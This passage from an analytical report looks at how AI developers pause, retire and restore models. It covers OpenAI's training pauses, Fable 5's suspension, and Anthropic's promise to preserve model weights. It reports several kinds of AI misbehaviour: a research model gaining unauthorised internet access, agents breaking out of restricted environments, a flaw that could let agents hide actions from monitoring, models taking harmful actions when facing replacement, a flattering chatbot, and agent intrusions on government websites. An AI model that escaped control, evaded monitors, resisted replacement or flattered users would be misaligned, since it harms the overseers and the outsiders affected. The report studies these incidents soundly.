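All four pauses ended, and the three with known dates lasted less than three weeks. These cases give little support to the worry that a temporary stop will quietly become permanent. A company with a valuable model and waiting customers has strong reasons to switch it back on. The insurer might leave its agent off if the agent saved only a little staff time, because nobody would press for its return.

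These cases give more support to the worry that companies restart too soon than to the opposite worry. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and a research model gained unauthorised internet access about three weeks later. The two events may be unrelated, and a longer pause might not have prevented the second. But the August pause had clearly not dealt with every way a model in training could reach the outside world.

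Before resuming in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. This was much better evidence than a few days without incident would have been. Still, OpenAI set the test, judged the result and benefited from restarting. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

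Only Fable 5 needed outside approval to return, roughly as Han and Boyle recommend. The approval took less than three weeks, so requiring it need not leave a system switched off for months. However, the government that gave the approval had also ordered the suspension, and an authority that has publicly called a system dangerous may find it awkward to admit a mistake. Approval by a third party would avoid this problem.

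### Retired models and archived weights

Companies also withdraw models to replace them rather than to correct a particular fault, and these cases show how users are affected when a model disappears and comes back. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users objected, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they had become attached to its manner. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

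OpenAI could easily bring GPT-4o back because it still had the model and the equipment to run it. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, this time with about two weeks' notice, although software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given how many people use ChatGPT, that could be hundreds of thousands of users.

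In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. It extended the promise to future models with significant internal use. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement. Under this policy, Anthropic keeps retired models rather than deleting them, so it could in principle bring any of them back.

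Storing a model is much cheaper than offering it to the public. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it for customers requires many expensive chips, compatible software and staff to maintain the system. Anthropic said it continues to retire models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available rise roughly in proportion to their number.

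Anthropic's promise does not fully meet the standard for reversibility because it states no time or cost for bringing a model back. It guarantees that a retired model can be studied or revived, but a hospital that depended on the model would not know whether revival would take a day or a year. An operator that wants to rely on archived weights could publish a restoration time, keep the software needed to run the model, and occasionally test the whole process.

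Users can lose something even if the old model is restored perfectly. A business that rewrote its software for a newer model will not get back the money it spent, and a person who depended on talking to the old model may have had a bad few months. Archiving the weights doesn't stop these losses from growing with time, so a company that wants to limit them needs to give notice and keep the old model running during the changeover.

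Anthropic gave another reason for preserving weights, unrelated to users. In fictional test scenarios, some of its models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. A credible promise of preservation might make such behaviour less likely, though this is an open question. If it does, deleting misbehaving models could make a developer's other models harder to correct.

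### Pauses that nobody hears about

If the insurer published accounts only of the pauses that uncovered a fault, readers would conclude that every pause was justified, because they would never hear about the far more numerous false alarms. Published cases therefore cannot show how often a pause is unnecessary, which is one of the main things an operator would want to know before adopting a rule that allows only reversible corrections.

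Fable 5 is the only case here in which the developer called the stop unwarranted, and the only one in which someone else imposed it. OpenAI presented its own pause of the long-horizon model as a success for its safety process. Both companies may be right, but each gave the account that reflects best on itself.

Even an honest company may not know whether its pause was necessary, because it cannot see what would have happened without the pause, except in a simulation like the one in *RESCUE*. OpenAI partly made up for this by replaying earlier tasks, and other companies could run a similar test after each pause and publish the result.

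The public also hears about only some faults. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times, and only a few of these incidents have become well known. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour, together with six reports. None covered the Medicare incident, although OpenAI had known about it for a month. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI takes longer to report incidents that affect outsiders, for security reasons. Early reports will therefore tend to omit incidents that harmed outsiders.

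More searching will probably uncover more cases. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it was reviewing tests as far back as November 2025. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had examined hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites, as The News International reported. That is useful evidence, but Anthropic was searching its own records, and a search can miss the same faults that the original monitor missed.

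In November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that Australia will create a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. These reports should give a better idea of how often serious faults occur and how long companies take to find them. They would not show how many pauses were false alarms unless companies also had to report pauses in which they found no fault.

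None of these companies deleted a model for misbehaving, so the cases don't allow a direct comparison between reversible and irreversible corrections. The delay varied widely between faults. OpenAI took about three days to start correcting a widely used chatbot that flattered people, but nearly two months to discover an intrusion that no users were in a position to report.
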